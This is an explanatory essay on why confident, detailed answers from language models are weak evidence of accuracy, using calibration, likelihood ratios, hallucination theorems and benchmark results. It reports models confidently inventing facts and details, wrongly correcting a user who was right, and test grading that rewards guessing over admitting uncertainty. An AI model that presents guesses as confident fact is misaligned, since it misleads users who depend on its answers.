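# Why fluent, confident recall by language models is weak evidence of accuracy

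## What confidence, detail and accuracy mean, and when evidence is weak

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and many people now use them to look up facts. The answers tend to read well whether they are true or false, so a reader who does not already know the answer often has to judge it mostly by how it sounds. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood from a model a hallucination.

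In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three models on 11 November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. None searched the web. GPT-5 answered that the letters have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to represent the variation among many genomes in one graph (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024).

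Claude's answer does not fit the initials, which a reader can check in a few seconds. The other two answers do fit, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone that they are wrong. None of the models responded with a refusal or "I don't know."

### Recall from the weights

During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. When someone then asks a question and supplies no documents or search tool, the weights are all the model has to work with. It computes a probability for every possible next word, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

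P(answer) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

When a language model recalls something from its weights, it generates the answer word by word. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) contrasts this kind of recall with older search systems, which return documents that match a query. A library catalogue returns an empty list when nothing matches. A language model always produces a next word, and it produces "I don't know" only if training has made those words probable at that point.

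Language models are less accurate on facts that appeared rarely in their training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many related documents were in its training data. A small share of facts, such as the capital of France, appear there constantly, while most appear rarely. Here, "long-tail facts" means the rare ones, though Badhe and colleagues note that the field has no single agreed definition, and some researchers include whole languages or professional specialisms. An example of a long-tail fact comes from a sample question in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) about which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

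### Fluency, expressed confidence, internal confidence and detail

These four properties can vary separately, and a reader can see only some of them. People treat them as one when they say that an answer "sounds right".

Fluency is how smoothly and grammatically an answer reads. A model can be fluent on subjects it has learned almost nothing about, because almost every sentence in its training text helps it learn grammar, while a rare fact may appear in only one document.

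Expressed confidence is the certainty a reader finds in the wording, including any percentage the answer states. It usually takes the form of a plain, unqualified statement. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, sorted the answers of five models into those with a hedge such as "I think" or "might", those with emphatic wording such as "definitely", and a middle group of mostly flat declarative sentences. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic and 73.2% fell in the middle group, so a reader who distrusts only emphatic answers will miss nearly all of the errors.

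Internal confidence comes from the model's own probabilities, which readers do not normally see. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared several confidence measures across five models. Two internal measures, the probability of the words in the answer and a measure of uncertainty over its possible meanings, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence expressed in the wording did. Some information about reliability is therefore present inside the model but missing from its wording, although internal confidence can still be high for a false answer.

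Detail is the number of specific, checkable claims in an answer, such as names, dates and places. An answer can be hedged but detailed, like "I think two brothers founded it in Leeds in 1987", or confident with almost no detail, like "It is definitely a bank". The stock exchange listing in Claude's answer is a detail, and adding "perhaps" would not change that.

### Calibration and discrimination

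A weather forecaster who gives a percentage chance of rain each morning is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the answers it assigns 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels.

If this forecaster works in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

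The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones scores 1, and random confidence scores 0.5. A model that always reports 0.6 confidence also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

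A source can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a source might get 60 of 100 questions right, attaching 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. Its AUC is 1, but its calibration is terrible, because its average stated confidence is about 95% when only 60% of its answers are right, and the answers marked 90% are never right. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct for it by reading "99%" as certain and "90%" as false. Poor discrimination can't be fixed by rescaling in this way, because, as Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, converting confidence scores to a new scale leaves the AUC unchanged as long as their order stays the same.

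In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for matching its stated confidence to its correctness. Calibration error fell, but the AUC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few habitual confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, without learning to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A low calibration error is therefore a poor reason to trust one answer from a model over another.

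### What an assured answer adds

Most answers come with no percentage attached, so the reader has to decide how far an assured tone should shift belief. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the share of right answers that show a sign, such as an assured tone, divided by the share of wrong answers that show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that in medical testing this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is true after seeing the sign equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

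Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and that 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones sound confident.

- Likelihood ratio: 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19
- Odds of truth before hearing the tone: 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5
- Odds afterwards: 1.5 × 1.19 = 1.78, which is a probability of 64%

Counting the answers gives the same figure. Of the 89 that sound confident, 57 are right and 32 are wrong, so 64% are right. Knowing that an answer sounds confident therefore raises the probability that it is right from 60% to 64%.

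The other 11 answers are hedged, and only 3 of them are right, so a hedge lowers the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 27%. In this example, a hedge is much stronger evidence about accuracy than confidence is, but only about one answer in nine is hedged.

These figures are invented but close to measured ones. Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to their five models, once in full and once with the key reference removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. That left 88.9% of right answers and 75.3% of wrong ones unhedged, a likelihood ratio of 1.18. About 56% of all attempted answers were right, compared with about 60% of the unhedged ones. The AUC of the wording was 0.56. The study shows that a ratio this near to 1 occurs with real models, but it does not settle the matter for long-tail facts, because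 half of the prompts were deliberately incomplete and the questions were not chosen for rarity.

How close to 1 a ratio must be to count as weak evidence is partly a convention. Forensic scientists have had to set one because they report the strength of evidence to juries. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, provides a verbal scale for cases with limited data. The table shows this scale and how each ratio changes two starting points.

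| Likelihood ratio | Wording on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale | Chance of truth, starting from 60% | Chance of truth, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | does not help to decide (about 1 to 3) | 64% | 12% |
| 3 | boundary between no help and "slightly more probable" | 82% | 25% |
| 10 | boundary between "slightly more probable" and "more probable" | 94% | 53% |
| 100 | boundary between "more probable" and "much more probable" | 99% | 92% |

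A ratio of 1.19 is weak by any standard. The scale may seem strict at the low end, since a ratio of 3 takes a reader from 60% to 82%, a gain most people would welcome. Confidence isn't inherently weak evidence, because an eyewitness's first statement of confidence can be informative when the police run the lineup under what psychologists call pristine conditions.

### How often confident answers are right

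How often confident answers are right is easy to confuse with how much evidence a confident tone provides. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities and gets 95 in 100 right, with the same likelihood ratio of 1.19 for a confident tone. Its confident answers are right 96% of the time. A user would reasonably come to trust them, and might put this down to the tone. But the tone raises the probability of a correct answer by less than one percentage point. That probability was already 95% because the questions were easy for the model.

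If the same user moves on to obscure questions, where perhaps one answer in ten is right, the model sounds just as confident, and its confident answers are right 12% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total evidence, which is everything that bears on a claim, from incremental evidence, which is what one new item adds. The claim that confident recall is weak evidence is about incremental evidence, so it can hold even when most confident answers are true.

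A related mistake is to read "95% of right answers sound confident" as "95% of confident answers are right". In the example of 100 answers above, 64% of the confident answers were right. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to warn against it in their reports.

### Why added detail cannot make an account more probable

A detailed answer is entirely true only if every claim in it is true. If an answer contains ten details, each independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average nine of the ten will be correct, so the answer will usually look accurate in a spot check, but about two in three such answers contain at least one error. This is why researchers often use claim-level scoring, in which they split an answer into single factual claims and check each one.

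Real details are seldom independent. If a model has the right scientific paper, the authors, year and journal will probably all be right, and if it has the wrong paper, they may all be wrong. This dependence can move the chance that all ten details are true far from 35%. With each detail at 90%, that chance could be as high as 90%, if the details are always either all true or all false, or as low as zero, if exactly one is always wrong. It can't exceed 90% because two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They also found that people's intuitive judgements break this rule, because a fuller description can seem more typical of the case being judged. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) concludes that extra detail can make a story seem more plausible while making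 it less probable.

Dependence also limits how much details can support one another. The listing on the New York Stock Exchange makes Claude's fund seem more real, but the listing can be real only if the fund is. A reader who treats the name and the listing as two separate reasons for belief counts one guess twice, an error the Forensic Science Regulator warns experts to avoid when combining observations. But if an independent source confirms one detail, the details connected to it also become more credible.

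Detail can still be evidence of knowledge. The conjunction rule compares a longer account with a shorter one, but it does not cover what a reader may infer from a source's ability to supply the longer one. Someone who can describe the wallpaper in a house is more likely to have been inside than someone who cannot. The strength of this evidence is again a likelihood ratio: how often the source gives that much detail when it has learned the facts, divided by how often it does so when it has not. For a person who would have to invent the wallpaper, the ratio may be well above 1. For a model, it depends on how readily the model writes such detail without having learned it. If the model describes nonexistent funds as fully as real ones, the ratio is 1 and the detail is not evidence of knowledge.

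## How a model writes fluent detail about facts it barely learned

How readily a model writes detail it has not learned depends on its two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, its developer trains it on example conversations and graded answers until it behaves as an assistant. After pretraining, the model writes fluently but has many gaps in its factual knowledge. Post-training could teach it to acknowledge those gaps, but often teaches it to guess.

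### Why true training text still leads to false answers

A model trained only on true sentences might seem bound to write only true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise by comparing two tasks: writing a valid answer, and judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false but plausible ones. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a statement if the probability is above a cutoff of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The first theorem links mistakes on this test to errors in the model's own writing:

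error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof shows that each one carries over into writing.

- Accepting a false statement: each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
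- Rejecting a true statement: the model has given this statement a probability below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, text below the cutoff is as common in its output as in the training text. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that output, so false ones fill the rest.

V/E is small when a question has many wrong answers. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so V/E is large and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will make any errors. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by multiplying the probability of everything above the cutoff by one constant and then rescaling, and training finds improvements of that kind.

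### The birthday example

Birthdays are arbitrary facts because nothing else about a person predicts them. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model has learned nothing about it. Kalai and colleagues use this in their proof by imagining that someone picks the date at random after training. No judge could then tell the correct date from a wrong one better than chance, so any judge would be wrong half the time. A calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, so if it answers such questions, it gets nearly all of them wrong.

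Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such questions come up, using the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once. Suppose a large body of text mentions birthdays, and 80% of the mentions concern famous people whose dates recur, while the other 20% concern people whose birthday appears once, perhaps in an obituary. By Turing's method, about 20% of further mentions would concern somebody new. Under the theorem on arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong.

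The exact bound holds with 99% probability and subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ near zero, a once-seen share of 20% gives a floor of about 19%. With a million examples, the same share gives a floor of only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule is accurate only with a lot of data. A calibrated model can come close to the floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every birthday in its training data and picks a random date for the others, and its error rate is about 20%.

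This learner makes no mistakes on the birthdays it saw once. All its errors concern people missing from the text, and the share of birthdays seen once matters only because it estimates how many such people there are. Real models do worse because they often fail to learn a fact from one exposure, as Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts suggest. The bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors wherever these assumptions fail.

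Kalai and colleagues also note that the bound does not explain the invented references that models are known for. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so few references should appear only once in the training data. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

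In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of once-seen facts increased. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theorem, under which a calibrated model has to make these errors but a miscalibrated one may avoid them.

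### Why the sentences still read well

The theorem's lower bound on errors in grammar or spelling is close to zero, because a good model learns these recurring patterns well enough to rarely misjudge them.

Older language models often made grammatical mistakes that showed readers their limits. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". Both end in the same two words, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Modern models use far more context and rarely make such mistakes, so readers have lost one visible sign of a weak source.

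The same patterns supply detail. A model is trained on many sentences saying that somebody was born on a certain day in a certain town. It learns that such sentences contain a day, a month, a year and a place, and which years are likely for a jazz musician or a medieval bishop. For an obscure person, it may have learned all of this but not the correct date. Claude probably invented the fund in the PGGB example in a similar way. Funds of the kind it described often trade on a stock exchange, so a description of one would naturally mention a listing.

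### A model that can say "I don't know"

These bounds describe pretrained models, but the assistants people use have also been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model that can abstain need not hallucinate at all. Their memorising learner would make no errors if it said "I don't know" instead of picking a random date. Its output would then contain many more abstentions than the training text, so δ would rise to about 20% and the floor would fall to zero. They conclude that post-trained models should be poorly calibrated, where "calibrated" means only that the output resembles the training text. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense.

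Adding more "I don't know" statements to the pretraining text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already covers text that contains them. The memorising learner abstains about as often as such statements appear in the text and still guesses the rest of the time.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how errors would be scored. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini declined 2.6% and got 76.8% wrong. A released model can therefore avoid some errors by abstaining, but more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini did give were still wrong.

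Abstention also changes how strongly an answer suggests accuracy. When told to make its best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. So it still gave roughly 73% of the answers it would have got right and 27% of those it would have got wrong. The fact that it answered therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favor of the answer being right. The same calculation for o4-mini gives about 1.05, because o4-mini answers nearly every question, whether or not its answer is right.

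### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks like the better of the two models, with 20.6% of the questions right against 16.0%. But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is the better policy whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses random dates for 1,000 birthdays it has never seen will score about 3 points and give about 997 false answers, while a model that answers "I don't know" every time will score zero.

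A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing lower a model's expected score. Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses three points, the chance must be above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests, mostly from public leaderboards, and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model marks answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6 points, while "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user. Language models used as markers also sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, which rewards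 length as well as guessing.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data and training methods partly by test scores, so habits that raise scores tend to survive. They do not measure how strong this selection is. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, so the selection is not overwhelming. Human ratings also influence models during post-training, and they may favour confident answers for different reasons.

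### How post-training changes internal confidence

Post-training affects a model's probabilities as well as its willingness to answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five small open models with 7 to 14 billion weights before and after post-training. They asked 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and measured each model's internal confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this figure was at least 95%.

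The last two columns below follow from their counts. They show what share of all the answers at or above 95% confidence were right.

| Model | Confident errors before post-training | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers right, before | Share right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
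| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, while confident right answers became only about two to four times as common. Internal confidence of 95% or more had been strong evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio between about 22 and 45 depending on the model, but post-training reduced the ratio to between about 4 and 10. That is still much stronger evidence than unhedged wording, which has a ratio of 1.18 based on Sadi and colleagues' figures, but readers normally see only the wording.

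The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. After post-training, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown by question set. Accuracy falls in the main comparison and rises in the breakdown. Confident errors increase at least several-fold in every version, so the direction of the effect seems reliable. The prompt also asked for "only the entity name", which left little room for "I don't know". The experiment therefore shows how post-training shifts probabilities when a model has to name something, not how often an assistant would choose to answer.

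Some of the increase came from the chat format that assistants use. When Huang and colleagues removed it and gave the post-trained models a bare question, confident errors were still between 4 and 14 times as common as in the original models. To see which part of training was responsible, they followed a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers had published the model at each stage:

- after pretraining, 63 confident errors
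- after training on example conversations, 258
- after training on pairs of better and worse answers, 621
- after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, 852

Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to direct preference optimisation, the training method used for pairs of answers. It rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one. The reward has no upper limit, so training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge to support it. The last stage is closer to the grading that Kalai and colleagues describe, because an automatic checker passes or fails each answer.

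They also took confident errors from post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and checked where the first word, or piece of a word, of the true answer ranked among the model's candidates. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks about well-known things, its median rank was 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the median rank was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. The first piece of the true answer fell outside the top 100 in 35% of Mistral's confident errors on PopQA, compared with 8% on TriviaQA.

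When a model is confidently wrong about something well known, it often ranks the right answer close behind the wrong one, but with obscure subjects it may give the right answer very little probability. The two collections differ in more than rarity, so comparing them only approximates a comparison of rare facts with common ones.

A model often repeats an error when asked the same question again. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers for each confident error, using a setting that lets the model vary its wording, and in about 68% of cases the model kept giving the same false name. A repeated answer can mean that the model gives one wrong answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, so users who take repetition for confirmation may be misled.

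### More popular answers

When a model has only a weak link to the true answer, it can give a wrong answer that has a stronger link. One error Huang and colleagues describe is the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. John le Carré wrote it, but Fleming created James Bond and is probably the more famous spy novelist. If a model links this title only faintly to le Carré, it could name Fleming instead because it links him much more strongly to spy novels.

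Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether famous names attract models in this way. They gave each of 12,210 questions four options and measured popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages. Across six versions, the question and the right answer mostly stayed the same while the popularity of the wrong options changed. In one version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, and in another, all three were less popular. A further version replaced the right answer with "None of the above". They ran the six versions on 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights.

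The results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, were as follows:

| Popularity of the option chosen | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53% | 46% |
| Medium | 57% | 57% |
| High | 52% | 4% |

The fall in accuracy to 4% comes largely from the design of the questions. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, anyone who picks the most popular option will be wrong. Averaged over all models and question sets, accuracy was 43.8% with more popular wrong options and 43.3% with less popular ones, so the popularity of the wrong options hardly changed how often the models were right.

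Abdallah and colleagues also report that 29% of the errors with popular rivals were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the rivals were obscure. They take this as a sign that popularity pulled the models away from answers the models had learned. But since overall accuracy was similar with both kinds of rivals, roughly as many questions must have been answered correctly only when the rivals were popular.

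The questions whose correct answer was "None of the above" give better evidence that a name's popularity affects the models' choices, though the effect was modest. The models chose the most popular name 34% of the time, compared with an average of 27% to 28% for each of the two less popular names. The larger problem was that they chose a name 89% of the time and the correct "None of the above" only 11% of the time.

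In the table, the models' confidence stayed between 52% and 57% whether the options they chose were right about half the time or almost never. Their confidence therefore could not be used to detect when they had chosen a famous wrong answer, whatever the reason for the choice.

### The Seinfeld test

When a model recalls something from its weights, it has to produce the rival answer itself, whereas in a multiple-choice test the experimenter supplies it. The blogger shubhamg studied a case of this in mid-2026, in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*. The case comes from a 1995 episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he will not admit to a police officer that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only advises him that "it's not a lie if you believe it."

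The author asked several Claude models about the scene without giving them web search. One prompt asked directly which character takes the test. Another was a typo-filled message, typed by the author on a phone, that correctly assumed Jerry was hiding his taste for the show. Claude Opus 4.8 often replied that the character was George. The author sent the phone message with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives its models in the Claude app, and also sent a tidied version. The table shows how often each model named the wrong character when asked directly, and how often it wrongly corrected the user in the other three cases.

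| Claude model | Direct question | Message with typos | Message with typos, app instructions | Tidied message, app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
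| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 almost always had the fact right when asked directly, but without the app's instructions, 63% of its replies to the untidy message contradicted the user, who was right. Sonnet 4.6 agreed about Jerry in 31 of its 36 replies to the same message, which looked like knowledge, but it was wrong every time the question did not mention him. Haiku 4.5 declined to answer the direct question all 36 times. The three models could respond to the same gap or weak memory by correcting the user, agreeing or abstaining.

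The author argues that a model defends the most "fluent" version of a memory, the one that comes most easily because people have retold it more often or because it suits the character. ("Fluent" here does not refer to smooth, grammatical prose.) George is the obvious person to cheat a lie detector, and the episode includes a joke about it. The theory fits Opus 4.8 well but Sonnet 5 less well, because when Sonnet 5 corrected the user, it attributed the scene to Elaine or Kramer and never to George. Nobody has checked how often the different versions appear in the training text, so the cause remains a guess.

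This is a pilot study by one person, and its main result comes largely from one scene. Each figure is based on a small number of replies, all the systematic data concern Claude models, and other Claude models did most of the marking, with spot checks by the author. The effect also seems narrow. Questions about five well-established facts produced no errors in 40 attempts with untidy wording, and another 15 questions about fiction produced only one clear case of a wrong character. Questions about real people produced no swapped roles. The study does show that a model can have a fact available and still override it with a confident falsehood when the wording changes.

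The supporting details were less stable than the central fact. In one reply, Opus 4.8 made George the person taking the test, gave him a girlfriend called Gwen and had Jerry speak George's famous line. These changes fit together, which is an expected result of word-by-word generation, because once "George" is in the text, the probable continuations are those that suit a story about George.

Models also got details wrong in answers that had the main point right. shubhamg found that Fable 5 correctly named Jerry but said that Kramer had coached him. Opus 5 correctly named Jerry but called the police officer Celia in one answer and Gretchen or Gail in others. Her name in the script is Cathy Tierney. Because an invented girlfriend appeared in both right and wrong answers, a reader could infer very little from her about whether the model had remembered who took the test.

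## How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy on rare facts

A model shows some confidence by answering instead of saying "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides figures for working out how well this confidence indicates accuracy. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched this version of its test in October 2026 with results for 86 models.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a test of specialist knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program generated the questions from authoritative publications, and the researchers kept only those hard enough that just an expert should know the answer. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The researchers chose questions for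 difficulty, not for how rarely the answers appear in training text, so this is only an approximate test of rare facts. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

Another language model grades the replies. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that states a lack of knowledge counts as not attempted. Two figures summarise the grades:

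net score = % correct − % incorrect

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). When the benchmark's first version appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy, so models have improved more than the difference in scores shows.

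### What a decision to answer is worth

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2's results work out as follows:

- Correct: 79
- Incorrect: 79 − 67 = 12
- Partially correct or not attempted: 100 − 79 − 12 = 9
- Share of its right and wrong answers that are right: 79 ÷ 91 = 87%
- Hallucination rate: 12 ÷ 21 = 57%

On the same questions, Fable 5.2 is usually right when it answers, but when it does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

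The likelihood ratio of answering is how often a model answers when it can get the question right, divided by how often it answers when it can't. If the models always answer the questions they can get right, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75, for Fable 5.2 and 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Knowing that Fable 5.2 answered raises the chance that it is correct from 79% to 87%.

The table adds two models from the first version of the test. The last two columns show how much a model's decision to answer would change the confidence of a reader who started at 60% or 10%, assuming the hallucination rate is the same on easier and harder questions.

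| Model | Hallucination rate | Likelihood ratio of answering | Chance of truth, starting from 60% | Chance of truth, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 test | 81% | 1.2 | 65% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 57% | 1.75 | 72% | 16% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 test | 26% | 3.8 | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) | 4% | 25 | 97% | 74% |

On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a likelihood ratio of 1.75 does not help decide whether a claim is true, while a ratio of 25 makes the claim "more probable". The same sentence can therefore be stronger evidence from one model than from another.

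The ratio also differs from reliability. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 answered 39% of all the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%, but of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got about 44% right and Haiku 42%. GPT-5 had learned more of the facts, while Haiku more often declined to answer when it hadn't learned them. In the current test, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate at 8%, so a model doesn't need to have learned many facts to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

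These ratios are approximate because Artificial Analysis publishes rounded figures. Fable 5.2's could be from about 1.6 to 2.0, and Carbon's from about 22 to 29. The net score counts partially correct answers as neither right nor wrong, and treating them as attempts would lower both ratios somewhat.

The assumption that a model never declines a question it could have got right matters more. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini declined about a quarter of the questions it could have got right. Suppose Carbon answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, gave 1.6 wrong answers (4% of the other 40) and declined the rest, including 20 it could have got right. It would then have answered 75% of the 80 questions it could get right and 8% of the other 20, a ratio of about 9 rather than 25. The figures of 1.75 and 25 are therefore best read as upper limits. They also come from a test that tells models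 to abstain when unsure, which users rarely do.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

A model's stated confidence could help a reader judge its answer, provided that confidence falls as questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right.

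The average does not show that the models' confidence erred in different directions on hard and easy tests. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. They were mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which can vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model outputs a guess of the age at death and its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables rather than estimating it from a sample of answers.

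| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

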